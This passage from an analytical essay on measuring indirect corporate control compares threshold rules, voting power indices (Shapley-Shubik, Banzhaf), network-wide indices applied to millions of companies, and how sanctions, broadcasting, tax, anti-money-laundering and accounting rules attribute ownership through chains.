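Germany in the early 1990s was an unusual place to test these rules. Employees elected between a third and half of the supervisory board, and decisions such as mergers usually needed 75% of the votes, so a majority owner could have less control than one with the same stake elsewhere. Tracing chains also reveals less about control where one shareholder directly holds about half the votes than in a country where control depends on several smaller stakes.

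Evidence from East Asia, by contrast, gives the weakest-link rule some support. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, studied 1,301 listed companies in eight economies. Companies were worth more when the largest owner had a bigger claim on profits, and less when that owner's control exceeded the claim. They measured control by the weakest link, and only 43 of the companies had shares with different voting rights, so most of the excess control they measured came from chains. The rule evidently captured something real about control in these companies, though they did not test it against other measures.

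Share prices are also an indirect test of who has control. Almeida and colleagues found that Korean families tended to put companies that were already less profitable into pyramids. A company's profitability in the year before it joined a group helped predict where the family placed it, and its profits did not fall afterwards. A low valuation in a pyramid may therefore reflect the family's choice of companies rather than value the family took out of them.

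The German study is good evidence that the choice of rule can change a finding, but weak evidence that pyramids matter little in general. *Corporate Control around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2016) has data on the control of more than 40,000 listed companies in 127 countries, so a much broader test should now be possible.

### A better case for thresholds

Almeida and colleagues supply some of the theory that the weakest-link rule lacked. They assume that a family controls a company if it has at least a certain percentage of the votes, counting both its own votes and those held by every company it controls. The company's critical control threshold is the highest required percentage at which the family still controls it.

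In the test chain, the person controls all three companies if control requires 30% of the votes. If it requires 31%, B's stake in C is too small, and the person no longer controls C. The critical threshold is therefore 30%, the same as the weakest link. Almeida and colleagues show that the two are always equal in a simple chain.

The critical threshold is therefore the strictest standard of control that the person can still meet. Chains of 26% then 25% and of 90% then 25% have the same threshold because both owners lose the bottom company once the standard rises above 25%. The 90% owner has a much firmer hold on the middle company, but the threshold does not measure that.

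The method also works when one owner has several chains. Suppose a family has 60% of company A and 25% of company B. A has 20% of company C, and B has 15%. If control requires 25%, the family controls both A and B, so it casts 35% of the votes in C. If control requires more than 25%, the family does not control B and has only A's 20%, which is not enough to control C. The critical threshold for C is therefore 25%. Adding the weakest link of each chain gives 35%, but the family can cast that share of the votes in C only if it controls B.

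Almeida and colleagues applied this to 47 Korean family groups between 1998 and 2004. A regulator required the groups to report their full ownership, including unlisted companies. For the median company, the family could claim 13% of the profits, the critical threshold was 30%, and the family and the companies it controlled cast 68% of the votes. The 68% is the better guide to how easily the family would win a vote. The 30% shows how far the result depends on treating smaller stakes higher up as control.

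The critical threshold still takes no account of rival owners. If control requires 40% of the votes, the people with 60% and 40% of company L both count as controlling it, although the 60% holder wins every vote. This matters less in a study of groups that each have one known controlling family. But in other cases, a 40% holder may run a company or lose every vote, depending on who holds the other 60%.

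## Measuring the power to change a decision

A company has three shareholders, with 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, and decides by simple majority. None of them can win alone and any two can win together, so all three have the same power. Edwards and Weichenrieder use this example to introduce voting power indices, which measure how often a voter's choice decides the outcome. Unlike a threshold, an index takes account of how the remaining votes are spread among the other owners.

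The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, is based on a model in which shareholders vote for a proposal one at a time, in random order. The shareholder whose votes complete the majority is the pivot. A shareholder's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which they are the pivot.

| Order of joining | Pivot |
|---|---|
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 35% holder |
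| 45%, 20%, 35% | 20% holder |
| 35%, 45%, 20% | 45% holder |
| 35%, 20%, 45% | 20% holder |
| 20%, 45%, 35% | 45% holder |
| 20%, 35%, 45% | 35% holder |

Each shareholder is the pivot in two of the six orders, so each has an index of 1/3.

The Banzhaf index does not depend on the order. A shareholder's absolute Banzhaf index is the fraction of the ways the others could vote in which that shareholder's vote would change the result. The 45% holder faces four cases: both of the others vote yes, both vote no, only the 35% holder votes yes, or only the 20% holder does. The 45% holder's vote changes the result in the last two, so its index is 1/2. The other two shareholders also get 1/2. Many researchers normalize the scores by dividing each by their total, here 3/2, which gives 1/3 each.

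For a company with n voters, the definitions are:

- Shapley-Shubik index: the sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over every group of s other voters that loses without this voter and wins with them.
- Absolute Banzhaf index: the number of such groups divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.
- Normalized Banzhaf index: this voter's absolute index divided by the sum of everyone's.

The indices often disagree. *Measurement of Control Power in Corporate Networks* (Stach and Mercik, 2021) compares them for three voters with 3, 2 and 1 votes, when a decision needs 4. The largest voter can block any decision but needs one ally to pass it. Its Shapley-Shubik index is 66.7%, its normalized Banzhaf index is 60%, and its absolute Banzhaf index is 75%, because its vote changes the outcome in three of the four ways the other two can vote.

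The Shapley-Shubik and absolute Banzhaf indices also measure different things. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) describes the Shapley-Shubik index as a player's expected share of a fixed prize, which suits a question about money, such as how much the largest owner could take at the expense of the others. The absolute Banzhaf index is closer to a measure of influence, because it is the probability that a voter's choice changes the result if every other voter decides by tossing a coin.

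### One large shareholder and thousands of small ones

Many listed companies have one large shareholder and a lot of tiny ones. Suppose the large shareholder has a fraction x of the votes, less than half, and countless tiny shareholders split the rest. The large shareholder's Shapley-Shubik index is then x/(1 − x), but its Banzhaf index is 100%, however small x is. Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) works out how the two indices diverge.

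The Shapley-Shubik formula is easy to check for a stake of 30%. The large shareholder is equally likely to be at any point in the queue, and is the pivot if the small shareholders ahead of it hold between 20% and 50% of all votes. Small shareholders hold 70% in total, so the probability that the large shareholder is the pivot is 30/70, or 42.9%.

The Banzhaf result comes from treating each shareholder's vote as a coin toss. When thousands of small shareholders vote this way, their votes split almost evenly, so the large shareholder decides the outcome almost every time.

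The result can depend heavily on the assumption that the small shareholders are countless. Edwards and Weichenrieder compare two companies in which the largest shareholder has 5%. If an infinite number of small shareholders have the rest, the Shapley-Shubik index is 5.26% and the Banzhaf index is 100%. If 190 shareholders have 0.5% each, the Shapley-Shubik index is almost the same, at 5.24%, but the Banzhaf index is only 5.91%. They conclude that the Banzhaf index is extremely sensitive to assumptions about shareholders whom nobody can observe.

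Most of that drop comes from normalizing. With 190 small shareholders, the large one still has about a 53% chance of deciding a vote. Each small one has about a 4% chance, and dividing by the sum of everyone's chances shrinks the 53% to 5.91%. If 9,500 shareholders had 0.01% each instead, the large one's chance would be above 99.99%. The absolute index doesn't shrink merely because many other people also have a little influence, so it is better for estimating influence.

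But the near-certainty for a 5% holder is hard to believe, because it assumes that the other shareholders vote as if tossing coins. Real shareholders read the same news and often follow the same advice, so their votes can easily split 70 to 30, and then a 5% holder can't change the result. The Banzhaf index also did worst in the test on German companies. It gave most of the largest owners complete control, which left few differences between companies to explain their market values. Whether more control went with a higher or lower market value depended on the type of owner.

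The Shapley-Shubik index gives a more sensible answer than the weakest-link rule for Linotype-Hell, the typesetting company. The Siemens family has an index of 11.11% in Siemens AG, which has 44.44% in Linotype-Hell, so the family gets the product, 4.94%. Commerzbank has 50% of the voting power in Frega, which has 11.12% in Linotype-Hell, so the bank gets 5.56%. Frega's four owners together get about 11%, instead of the 66.7% they had under the weakest-link rule. By the Banzhaf index, the Siemens family has complete control and Commerzbank has none, a result that Edwards and Weichenrieder find implausible.

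### The test chain again

By the Shapley-Shubik index, the test chain's stakes of 60%, 40% and 30% are worth 100%, 40/60 = 66.7% and 30/70 = 42.9%.

| Method | Calculation | Person's score for C | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stakes | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 7.2% | The score measures a claim on profits |
| Weakest link | smallest of 60%, 40%, 30% | 30% | Only the smallest stake matters |
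| Shapley-Shubik | 1 × 0.667 × 0.429 | 28.6% | Any level of support among small shareholders is equally likely, and it varies separately at B and C |
| Banzhaf | 1 × 1 × 1 | 100% | Small shareholders vote independently and cancel out |

The figures of 28.6% and 30% are close only by coincidence. If B held 45% of C instead, the weakest link would be 40%, but the Shapley-Shubik calculation would give 54.5%.

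Neither index accounts for small shareholders who don't vote. If fewer than 42.9% of the small shareholders' votes are cast at C's meeting, B has a majority of the votes cast and cannot lose. Turnout can therefore matter more than the choice of index.

### When the chances multiply

Unlike multiplying ownership stakes, multiplying chances of being decisive can measure influence, and under certain conditions it is exactly right.

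Suppose nine people vote in three groups of three. Each person votes by tossing a coin, each group decides by majority, and a majority of the groups decides the outcome. A person decides their group's vote if the other two members split, which has a probability of 1/2. That group decides the outcome if the other two groups split, which also has a probability of 1/2. The groups vote independently, so the person's chance of deciding the outcome is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If all nine voted directly, a person would decide the outcome when the other eight split four to four, which happens in 70 of 256 cases, or 27.3%. Grouping therefore slightly reduces each voter's influence. With 27 people grouped by threes at three levels, the chance is 12.5%, compared with 15.5% in a direct vote.

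*Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) traces the underlying measure to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, which had been largely forgotten when John Banzhaf took up the idea in 1965. It applies the multiplication to Slovenia's National Council, whose members local councillors help to choose. A voter in the town of Velenje has a 0.8% chance of deciding the election of a local councillor. The councillor has a 14% chance of deciding who represents the town, and the representative has a 12.5% chance of deciding a vote in the National Council. Multiplying these gives the voter about a 1 in 7,000 chance of deciding a National Council vote. A voter in the capital, Ljubljana, has about a third of that influence. These figures also assume that people vote as if by coin toss, so the comparison between Velenje and Ljubljana is more useful than either number.

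Randolph and colleagues prove that the multiplication is exact if every vote is balanced, meaning that whenever one side lacks the votes to win, the other side has them. Majority votes without ties meet this condition, but supermajority votes do not. Suppose each of the three groups votes yes only if all its members agree. A person then has a 1/4 chance of being decisive in their group, and multiplying by the usual 1/2 for the group gives 12.5%. But each of the other two groups votes yes only one time in eight, so they seldom split, and the true chance is 5.5%. Randolph and colleagues correct for this by weighting each case at the upper level by how often the groups below would produce it. The same correction is needed when a chain runs through a company that requires 75% of the votes for a merger.

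The other indices don't multiply exactly even when every vote is balanced. Suppose a board has three seats. Two belong to individuals, and the third belongs to a group of three people who settle its vote by majority. For a member of the group:

| Index | Multiplying the two levels | Treating all five people as voters in one game |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Banzhaf | 25% | 25% |
| Normalized Banzhaf | 11.1% | 14.3% |
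| Shapley-Shubik | 11.1% | 13.3% |

*Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* proves that only the absolute Banzhaf index meets three conditions: no voter has negative power and at least one has some; a change in power depends only on which groups of voters have become able to win; and a voter's power in a two-level vote equals their power within their group multiplied by the group's power at the level above. The Shapley-Shubik index meets the first two, so it must fail the third.

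A board member's Shapley-Shubik index can also depend on whether another seat is held by an individual or a group. If an individual held the third seat, each of the other two board members would have an index of 33.3%. Giving that seat to the group lowers their scores to 30%, although nothing has changed for them. *Composition independence in compound games* introduces a separate condition that rules out such effects, and shows that this condition, combined with some standard ones, also leads to the Banzhaf index.

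Edwards and Weichenrieder's chain calculations multiply Shapley-Shubik and normalized Banzhaf scores. The results are reasonable approximations, but they are not the scores either index would give for the whole chain treated as a single vote.

### When votes move together

The argument for multiplying depends on independence, and a large vote shows how much this matters. Suppose ten million savers vote directly. If each votes by tossing a fair coin, one saver has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of deciding the result. If each is 51% likely to vote yes, that chance is practically zero because a tie is so unlikely.

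A third possibility is that all the savers share an unpredictable mood, so that any level of support from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Each saver's chance of changing the decision is then 1 in 10 million. This assumption reproduces the Shapley-Shubik index in any vote, so the difference between the indices is largely whether voters are assumed to decide independently or to share a mood.

Votes that move together within a group reduce each member's influence. If two people in a group of three always agree, the third never decides anything. Votes that move together across layers can have the opposite effect. In the test chain, A decides how B votes whenever support among B's small shareholders is between 1/6 and 5/6, and B decides what C does whenever support among C's small shareholders is between 2/7 and 5/7. If support varies independently at the two companies, the person's chance of being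 decisive is the product of the two chances, 28.6%. If support is always the same at both, A is decisive at B whenever B is decisive at C, so the person's chance is the smaller of the two, 42.9%.

The weakest-link idea holds when each company in a chain has one large shareholder and many small ones, and a single mood governs all the small shareholders across the chain. The person at the top then has exactly as much influence as the weakest link, provided each link is measured in voting power (B's 30% stake is worth 42.9%). Reality is probably somewhere between the two cases. A dispute over climate policy might influence how small shareholders vote at every company in a chain, whereas a dispute over one chief executive's pay would probably stay at that company.

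Past votes give a better estimate than either assumption. If support among C's small shareholders was between 2/7 and 5/7 in eight of the last ten contested votes, B would have been decisive in those eight, and 80% is a sensible estimate for that link. Ten votes is a small sample, and managers may have withdrawn proposals they expected to lose, but the estimate is at least based on how these shareholders have voted.

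### Several routes to the same company

Multiplying down a chain also fails when an owner can reach a company by more than one route. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) gives an example in which company T has three shareholders: P with 40%, Q with 30% and company R with 30%. Q and another investor, S, each own half of R.

Any two of T's shareholders can win a vote together, so each has an index of 1/3. Q and S each have an even chance of controlling R. When Q controls R, it casts 60% of the votes in T and always wins. When S controls R, Q has an index of 1/3. Q's power over T is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Multiplying and adding the indices would give Q only 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is too low because it doesn't account for Q always winning when it controls R. P and S have 1/6 each, even though P has the largest direct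 stake.

Yves Crama and Luc Leruth published a method in 2007 for computing the power indices of the shareholders at the top of a whole network. It treats the network as a set of interlocking majority votes and can handle companies that own shares in each other. For a network without loops, simulation can estimate a Banzhaf index. Each trial gives every ultimate owner a random yes or no vote, works out each company's vote from the top down, then changes one owner's vote and checks whether the company at the bottom changes its decision. The proportion of trials in which it does estimates that owner's influence. The simulation can also use correlated votes instead of independent coin tosses.

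Dominik Karos and Hans Peters proposed an index in 2015 that scores every company in the network as well as the owners at the top. For each company, they work out which groups of holders could control it, directly or through others, and use those groups to calculate each holder's Shapley-Shubik index. A holder's score is the sum of its indices over all companies, minus 1 if somebody controls the holder itself.

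Suppose a person owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a factory. The person gets 1 point for being able to control the holding company alone. Either the person or the holding company can control the factory, so they get half a point each. Each controlled company also loses 1 point, so the person's total is 1.5, the holding company's is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the factory's is −1. The scores always add up to zero. The holding company's negative score makes sense as a measure of who gives orders and who takes them, but it would poorly describe a fund manager whose own shareholders leave it alone.

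Abeltino and colleagues repeat a criticism by Mizuno and his co-authors that this index often reflects the size of stakes more than the power they bring. That seems too harsh, since none of the scores above would change if the person's stake rose from 60% to 90%.

In *Aggregated Power Indices for Measuring Indirect Control in Complex Corporate Networks*, Stach, Mercik and colleagues (2023) replaced the Shapley-Shubik index with ten others and added small shareholders, whom Karos and Peters had mostly left out. In their own example, the carmakers Porsche and Volkswagen, Karos and Peters ignored holders with 2.2% of Volkswagen and treated a further 9.9% as a single investor. They did include a local rule that major decisions at Volkswagen need four-fifths of the votes, which lets the state of Lower Saxony block them with just over 20%. An index calculated with simple majorities would not reflect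 that veto. Stach and Mercik's 2021 paper suggests measuring how much a particular link matters by deleting it, recalculating the network, and seeing how much power its holder loses.

### Forty-nine million companies

Mizuno and colleagues turned their example into the Network Power Index and applied it to 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders in the Orbis database for 2016. An exact calculation would have taken too long, so they used a simulation:

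1. For each company, draw shareholders at random until their votes pass 50%. The last one drawn is the pivot and controls the company for that round.
2. Label the company with the name of the owner who controls it.
3. In the next round, pool the votes of all holders that have the same label, and draw again.
4. After many rounds, count how often each company had each owner's label.

A holder's total score is the sum of all companies' revenues, each weighted by the holder's chance of controlling that company. BlackRock, the largest fund manager, ranked first by direct shareholdings alone, with $1.5 trillion, but 31,340th on the Network Power Index, with $260 million. The method treats BlackRock as an intermediary and passes its power up to BlackRock's own shareholders, the largest of which was the bank PNC, with 21%. Seven governments were in the top 20, with China first at $7.4 trillion and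 Norway second at $2.6 trillion.

The study also multiplied stakes along every route to estimate each owner's share of the same companies. China's power was 18% greater than its ownership share, and Norway's was 37% smaller. One would expect this, since China owns whole companies and Norway's oil fund has small stakes in thousands.

Few people who follow companies would accept that BlackRock has almost no power. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023) introduces a second measure from the same researchers, Network Power Flow. It uses the same kind of simulation but gives credit to every holder along the path of control. If a person controls company C through A and B in a round of the simulation, the Network Power Index credits C to the person alone, while Network Power Flow credits it to the person, A and B. Holders' scores therefore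 overlap, so adding them up makes no sense.

In data from December 2020, China scored $16.8 trillion, BlackRock $7.9 trillion and Vanguard $7.7 trillion. These amounts are less reliable than the ranking because they depend on two adjustments. To stop loops of ownership from inflating the scores, the calculation takes off 15% at each link, a figure borrowed from Google's method of ranking web pages. It then divides all the scores by 0.59 to offset the average effect of this reduction.

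A high score on this measure shows that control passes through a holder, but not who decides how that control is used. To find out, Mizuno and colleagues looked at who controls the holder. BlackRock's most powerful ultimate owner was the government of Kuwait, with a 14% chance of controlling it, so its managers are fairly free to make their own decisions. The Chinese oil company Sinopec and State Street, another big American fund manager, had similar scores, but China's government controlled Sinopec completely, while no ultimate owner had more than an 8% chance of controlling State Street.

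Both measures assume that a controlled company votes as its owner wishes "without exceptions". They also depend on accurate ownership data. The 2016 ranking wrongly included a nominee, HSBC Custody Nominees (Australia), as the twelfth most powerful holder. The 2020 results wrongly give Russia's government complete control of Lukoil, the country's best-known private oil company, possibly because the database lists a central share depository as an owner, as it does for the oil company Rosneft. Some of the revenue figures are probably wrong as well, since the 2016 data gave the electronics company Fujitsu direct power over companies with $729 billion in revenue, about 18 times its own annual sales.

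### How the methods compare

Abeltino and colleagues' January 2026 review rates each method on how well it identifies the owners at the top and how well it measures the layers in between.

| Method | Owners at the top | Layers in between |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf | Fair, for a single company | Poor |
| Karos and Peters | Good | Fair |
| Network control (Vitali and colleagues) | Good | Fair |
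| Network Power Index | Excellent | Fair |
| Network Power Flow | Good | Excellent |

The ratings are the reviewers' judgments, based on each method's theory and published applications rather than on tests against actual company decisions. "Fair" looks generous for the Network Power Index, since the review explains that the index misses what fund managers and subsidiaries contribute. The review mainly suggests rebuilding Network Power Flow on the Johnston index, which divides the credit for each winning group among the members whose departure would make it lose. This could help where several owners hold a company jointly, but it would not fix errors in the list of owners.

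In the 2016 data, Vanguard's index funds rank sixth in the world on the Network Power Index because the database records them as owners of Vanguard and records no owners above them. The calculation therefore treats the funds as if they had preferences of their own, and it leaves out the savers whose money they hold, such as the nurse with the workplace pension.

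## The rules that laws and accountants use

A bank deciding today whether to process a payment cannot simulate the ownership of 49 million companies, so laws and accounting standards rely on rules that people can mostly apply with a list of shareholders and simple arithmetic. The rules differ largely because they are meant to prevent different mistakes. If a sanctions rule misses a company, money reaches someone the government meant to cut off. A tax rule that attributes too much ownership to a shareholder may leave them owing tax on profits they can neither collect nor direct.

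The table applies five of these rules to the test chain, assuming company C is the kind of company each rule covers.

| Rule | Calculation for C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Tracing stops at A's 40% of B | C is free to trade |
| US broadcast ownership | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% | The person counts as an owner (5% is enough) |
| US tax on foreign companies | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.2% | The person does not count (10% needed) |
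| EU anti-money-laundering regulation | 7.2%, plus a separate test of control | The person counts only if A really controls B |
| International accounting standards | A reports between 12% and 100% of C's profit | Depends on who controls B and C |

### Sanctions and export controls

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, or OFAC, blocks people and organizations on its main sanctions list, which means Americans must freeze their property and may not deal with them. Its 50 percent rule extends this to any company in which blocked people own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. OFAC adds their stakes together, so two blocked people with 25% each are enough, even if they were sanctioned for unrelated reasons.

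An indirect stake counts in full if every company it passes through is at least 50% owned by blocked people, and otherwise not at all. If a blocked person owns half of one company, and that company owns half of another, the second company is also blocked, even though the person has a claim on only 25% of its profits. But a blocked person who owns 49% of a company that wholly owns another doesn't cause either to be blocked, despite having a claim on 49% of the profits. In the test chain, a sanctioned person's stake would cause A to be blocked, but not B or C. A US bank holding A's shares in B would still have to freeze them, because they are A's property.

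The rule stops sanctioned owners from trading through subsidiaries, and a bank can apply it without judging who controls each company. But it misses a sanctioned owner who controls a company with a 49% stake. It can also block a company that no sanctioned person controls, such as one in which two sanctioned people each own 25% but have never cooperated.

The obvious way around the rule is to sell a few shares or give them to someone who will cooperate. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how the Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each with one of his four young children as its only beneficiary. OFAC concluded that Potanin still had an interest in the foundations and kept their money from moving through US banks. OFAC also fined the venture capital firm GVA Capital about $216 million,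 partly for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through a nephew whom the firm knew to be a proxy.

The guidance lists warning signs, such as a sale below market price, a transfer just before sanctions begin, or a former owner who still uses the private jet. None of them is decisive alone. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension with the 50 percent rule. It cites a US trust that OFAC treated as blocked because a sanctioned person could direct it, even though that person did not hold a 50% stake. Davis Polk seems right about the tension. Signs of control are reasonable evidence that a sale was fake, but if control alone is enough to block an entity, a bank can no longer rely on ownership percentages.

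The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copied the 50 percent rule for export controls in September 2025. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the bureau's "affiliates rule" extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to foreign firms in which they own 50 percent or more, alone or together. Exporters who knew that a customer had a listed owner but could not find out the percentage had to get a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

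The affiliates rule lasted six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it until 10 January 2027. As of December 2026 the rule is still suspended, and it will return in January unless BIS acts again. Until then, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary can generally buy goods for its own use without a licence, even where its parent would need one. A count of restricted companies would have risen sharply when the rule took effect and fallen sharply when it was suspended, for reasons unrelated to who owns or controls them.

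### Broadcasting

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits how many radio and television stations one owner may have in a market, so it has to decide who counts as an owner. The FCC (1996) described the aim as finding holders with "a realistic potential to affect the programming decisions of licensees". This aim is closer to influence than the purpose of any other rule in this section.

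The FCC multiplies the ownership percentages along a chain but leaves out any above 50%. The FCC's *Multiple ownership* (2021) gives an example in which A owns 10% of X, X owns 60% of Y, and Y owns 25% of a station. With the 60% left out, X is treated as owning 25% of the station and A 2.5%. The usual benchmark is 5% of the votes, so X counts as an owner and A does not. eCFR's *Cable/BRS cross-ownership*, a rule for cable operators in the US government's online code of regulations (current to August 2026), has the same formula and example.

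Leaving out majority links makes sense because a majority owner wins every vote. But any smaller stake counts only as its percentage, even if the other shareholders have tiny stakes. In the test chain, A's 40% stake in B counts as 40%, although its voting power is 66.7% by the Shapley-Shubik index.

A small change in one holding can also change the formula's result a lot. Someone with 51% of a company that owns 9% of a station is credited with 9%, but someone with 50% is credited with only 4.5%, which is below the benchmark. A chain of four 40% stakes comes to only 2.6%, though its owner might dominate every company in it. As a safeguard, the FCC counts any interest that lets someone control a station, regardless of the formula, but somebody first has to show that the control exists.

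The FCC also counts power that does not come from shares:

- A station's directors and officers count as having an interest in it, whatever they own.
- A station owner who supplies more than 15% of the weekly airtime of another station in the same market counts as having an interest in that one too.
- If a trust holds the shares, anyone who can replace the trustee at will counts as a holder.

An investor could still avoid the 5% benchmark by lending money or buying non-voting shares. The FCC therefore counts investors whose loans and shares exceed 33% of a station's assets, if they also supply over 15% of its programming or have a stake in another station in the same market. Unlike the FCC's formula for votes, this test multiplies every link, including majorities, which gives 7.2% in the test chain.

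When shares are registered to someone other than their real owner, the FCC attributes them to whoever decides how to vote them. If the nurse's index fund held shares in a station, those shares would count as the fund manager's. But holdings by investment funds, insurers and bank trust departments generally count only at 20% or more, unless the holder has a representative among the station's directors or officers.

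The FCC will soon have fewer uses for these calculations. On 11 January 2027, it will end its ban on owning television stations that together reach more than 39% of American households, and it will review large deals case by case (FCC, 2026). In 2025, a federal court upheld the separate local limits on radio ownership and part of those on television, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

### Tax on foreign companies

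The United States taxes some shareholders on a foreign company's profits even if the company pays no dividend. This prevents Americans from leaving profits untaxed in a company they control abroad. Under sections 951 to 958 of the Internal Revenue Code, a foreign company is a "controlled foreign corporation" if American shareholders who each hold at least 10% together hold more than 50% of its votes or value.

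People could avoid those thresholds by spreading shares around the family, so the Code also credits a person with shares that their spouse, children, grandchildren and parents own, unless the relative is foreign and lives abroad. It treats a company with more than half the votes in another as holding all of them, much as the FCC does, but it doesn't do this for individuals. If the person in the test chain is American and the companies are foreign, A is a controlled foreign corporation because the person has 60% of it. B is not, because the person has only 24% and nobody else has 10%. The person's 7.2% of C is too small to count.

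These credited shares count toward whether a company is controlled, but they don't affect how much tax each shareholder owes. The tax depends on the shares a person owns directly or through foreign companies, calculated by multiplying the ownership percentages along each chain. A spouse's shares can therefore bring a company within the rules without increasing the other spouse's share of its taxable profit.

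The thresholds are easy to exploit when the owners are unrelated. If eleven Americans each own 9% of a foreign company, they own 99% of it together, but it is not a controlled foreign corporation because none of them owns 10%. A foreign company is also not a controlled foreign corporation if one American owns exactly half and a foreign partner owns the rest.

Attribution can also go wrong in the other direction. In 2017, Congress repealed a limit on treating a company as the owner of shares that its foreign owner holds. If a German parent owned one subsidiary in Ohio and another in France, the Ohio company then counted as owning the French one, even though it had no say over it, and the French company was classed as a controlled foreign corporation. Congress restored the limit in 2025, for foreign companies' tax years beginning after 31 December 2025, and added a narrower rule for American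 companies under foreign control.

### Money laundering

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, 2024/1624, has two tests for a company's beneficial owners. The ownership test multiplies a person's stakes along each chain and adds the results, and anyone who reaches 25% counts as a beneficial owner. The control test follows the chain one layer at a time. A person controls a company by holding more than half its shares or votes, or by other means, such as the right to appoint most of the board or an informal agreement.

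The regulation also covers the many chains that have control at one layer and a smaller stake at the next. Anyone who controls a company that directly owns at least 25% of another is a beneficial owner of the second. In the test chain, this rule makes the person a beneficial owner of company B. Multiplying the stakes gives the person 24% of B, just short of the threshold, but the person controls A, which owns 40% of B.

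Whether the person controls C depends on whether they also control B. A lacks a majority in B, so the investigator has to find out whether A can impose decisions on B in practice, which a share register cannot show.

The regulation is meant to catch hidden controllers, even if that means some false alarms. Someone who owns 25% of a company counts as a beneficial owner even if another shareholder owns the other 75% and wins every vote. A criminal with a 49% stake would be far above the threshold, but one with 24% could stay below it and have friends hold the rest under an unwritten agreement. That agreement counts as control under the regulation, but a bank is unlikely to find it.

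### Group accounts

Accountants worry instead that a parent company might hide debts in companies it controls. Under the international standard IFRS 10, a parent controls another company if it can direct the activities that matter most, gains or loses from the results, and can use its power to affect those results. It must then include all of that company's assets, debts and profits in its own accounts, and show separately how much belongs to outside shareholders. If the parent has significant influence but not control, another international standard, IAS 28, requires it to include only its share of the profit. A parent with at least 20% of the votes is presumed to have significant influence.

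Suppose C earns $100 and the other companies earn nothing of their own.

| Who controls whom | C's profit in A's accounts | Of which A's shareholders own |
|---|---|---|
| A controls B, and B controls C | $100 | $12 |
| A controls B, but B only influences C | $30 | $12 |
| A only influences B, and B only influences C | $12 | $12 |

The last column never changes, so the person's 60% of it is always $7.20. The judgment about control affects only how much of C appears in the accounts. The 7.2% and the 100% from the test chain can therefore both appear in one set of accounts without contradiction.

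IFRS 10 sets no fixed percentage for control. In its examples, a 48% holder has control if thousands of others hold the rest and none of them has more than 1%. A 45% holder lacks control if two others hold 26% each, because those two can outvote it. A 35% holder also lacks control if shareholders with 75% of the votes have been attending meetings, because winning then takes more than 37.5% of all votes.

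The same arithmetic works for the test chain. A's 40% is a majority at B's meetings if turnout is below 80%, and B's 30% is a majority at C's if turnout is below 60%. If turnout is usually 70% at both companies, A controls B but B does not control C, so the second row of the table applies.

Under IFRS 10, a fund manager that makes decisions for investors in return for an ordinary fee, with little of its own money at stake, is their agent and does not control the fund. The FCC takes almost the opposite approach and would attribute the fund's shares in a television station to the same manager. Both rules are sensible because the investors bear the fund's losses while the manager casts its votes.

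A company that wants to keep debts out of its accounts can hold 49% of the borrower and find a friendly partner for the other 51%. IFRS 10 tries to prevent this by counting the stakes of partners who act on the company's behalf, and options to buy more shares if the company could exercise them in practice. But the auditor has to judge whether the partner is independent, and much of the evidence comes from the company.

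### What a measure of influence can borrow

The most useful idea is to keep separate figures for profits and control, as the tax, EU and accounting rules all do in some form. For links below 50%, the accountants' method of checking who else holds shares and how many of them vote is better than any fixed threshold. The FCC's list is a reminder to look also for directors, suppliers and people who can replace a trustee, none of whom need to own shares.

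The thresholds themselves are less useful for estimating influence. Regulators need them because they have to decide yes or no, and where they set them depends on which mistake would be worse. A person's influence over a company hardly changes when their stake falls from 50% to 49%, but under the sanctions rule everything below that link goes from blocked to unblocked. The affiliates rule assumes the worst about an unknown stake. That makes sense when the aim is to keep goods from a listed company, but it would bias an estimate of influence upwards, so it would be better to give a range.

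None of these rules measures what would happen if a holder's wishes changed. The FCC's rule comes closest, but it tests only for a realistic potential to affect programming. The rules also largely exclude small shareholders. Ten million savers might together own most of a company, yet each would fall below every threshold in this section.

The results for different holders also can't be added together. In the test chain, the FCC's formula attributes 30% of C to B, 12% to A and another 12% to the person. These add up to 54%, but they all come from B's single 30% stake, so the total is meaningless. The overlap does no harm when the FCC compares each holder separately with a 5% benchmark.

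## Adding up influence without counting it twice

Some questions need a total rather than a result for one holder. Someone may want to know what share of a company belongs to people in the end, or how much the largest fund managers control between them. Both require adding up results for many holders, and the same shares can easily enter the sum more than once:

- A parent company and its subsidiary count as separate powers, although the parent directs both.
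- Companies own parts of each other, and the sum follows the same profits or votes round the loop.
- A fund gets credit for its shares, and its savers get credit for them again.
- An investor lends shares to somebody else, and both claim the votes.

Many of these errors produce totals above 100%, which is impossible both for people's claims on an organization's profits and for the votes at its meetings. In the test chain, the person can claim 7.2% of company C's profits, A's other shareholders 4.8%, B's other shareholders 18%, and C's own small shareholders 70%, for a total of 100%. Adding A's 12% and B's 30% would bring the total to 142%, because the shares of the people above A and B already include those claims.

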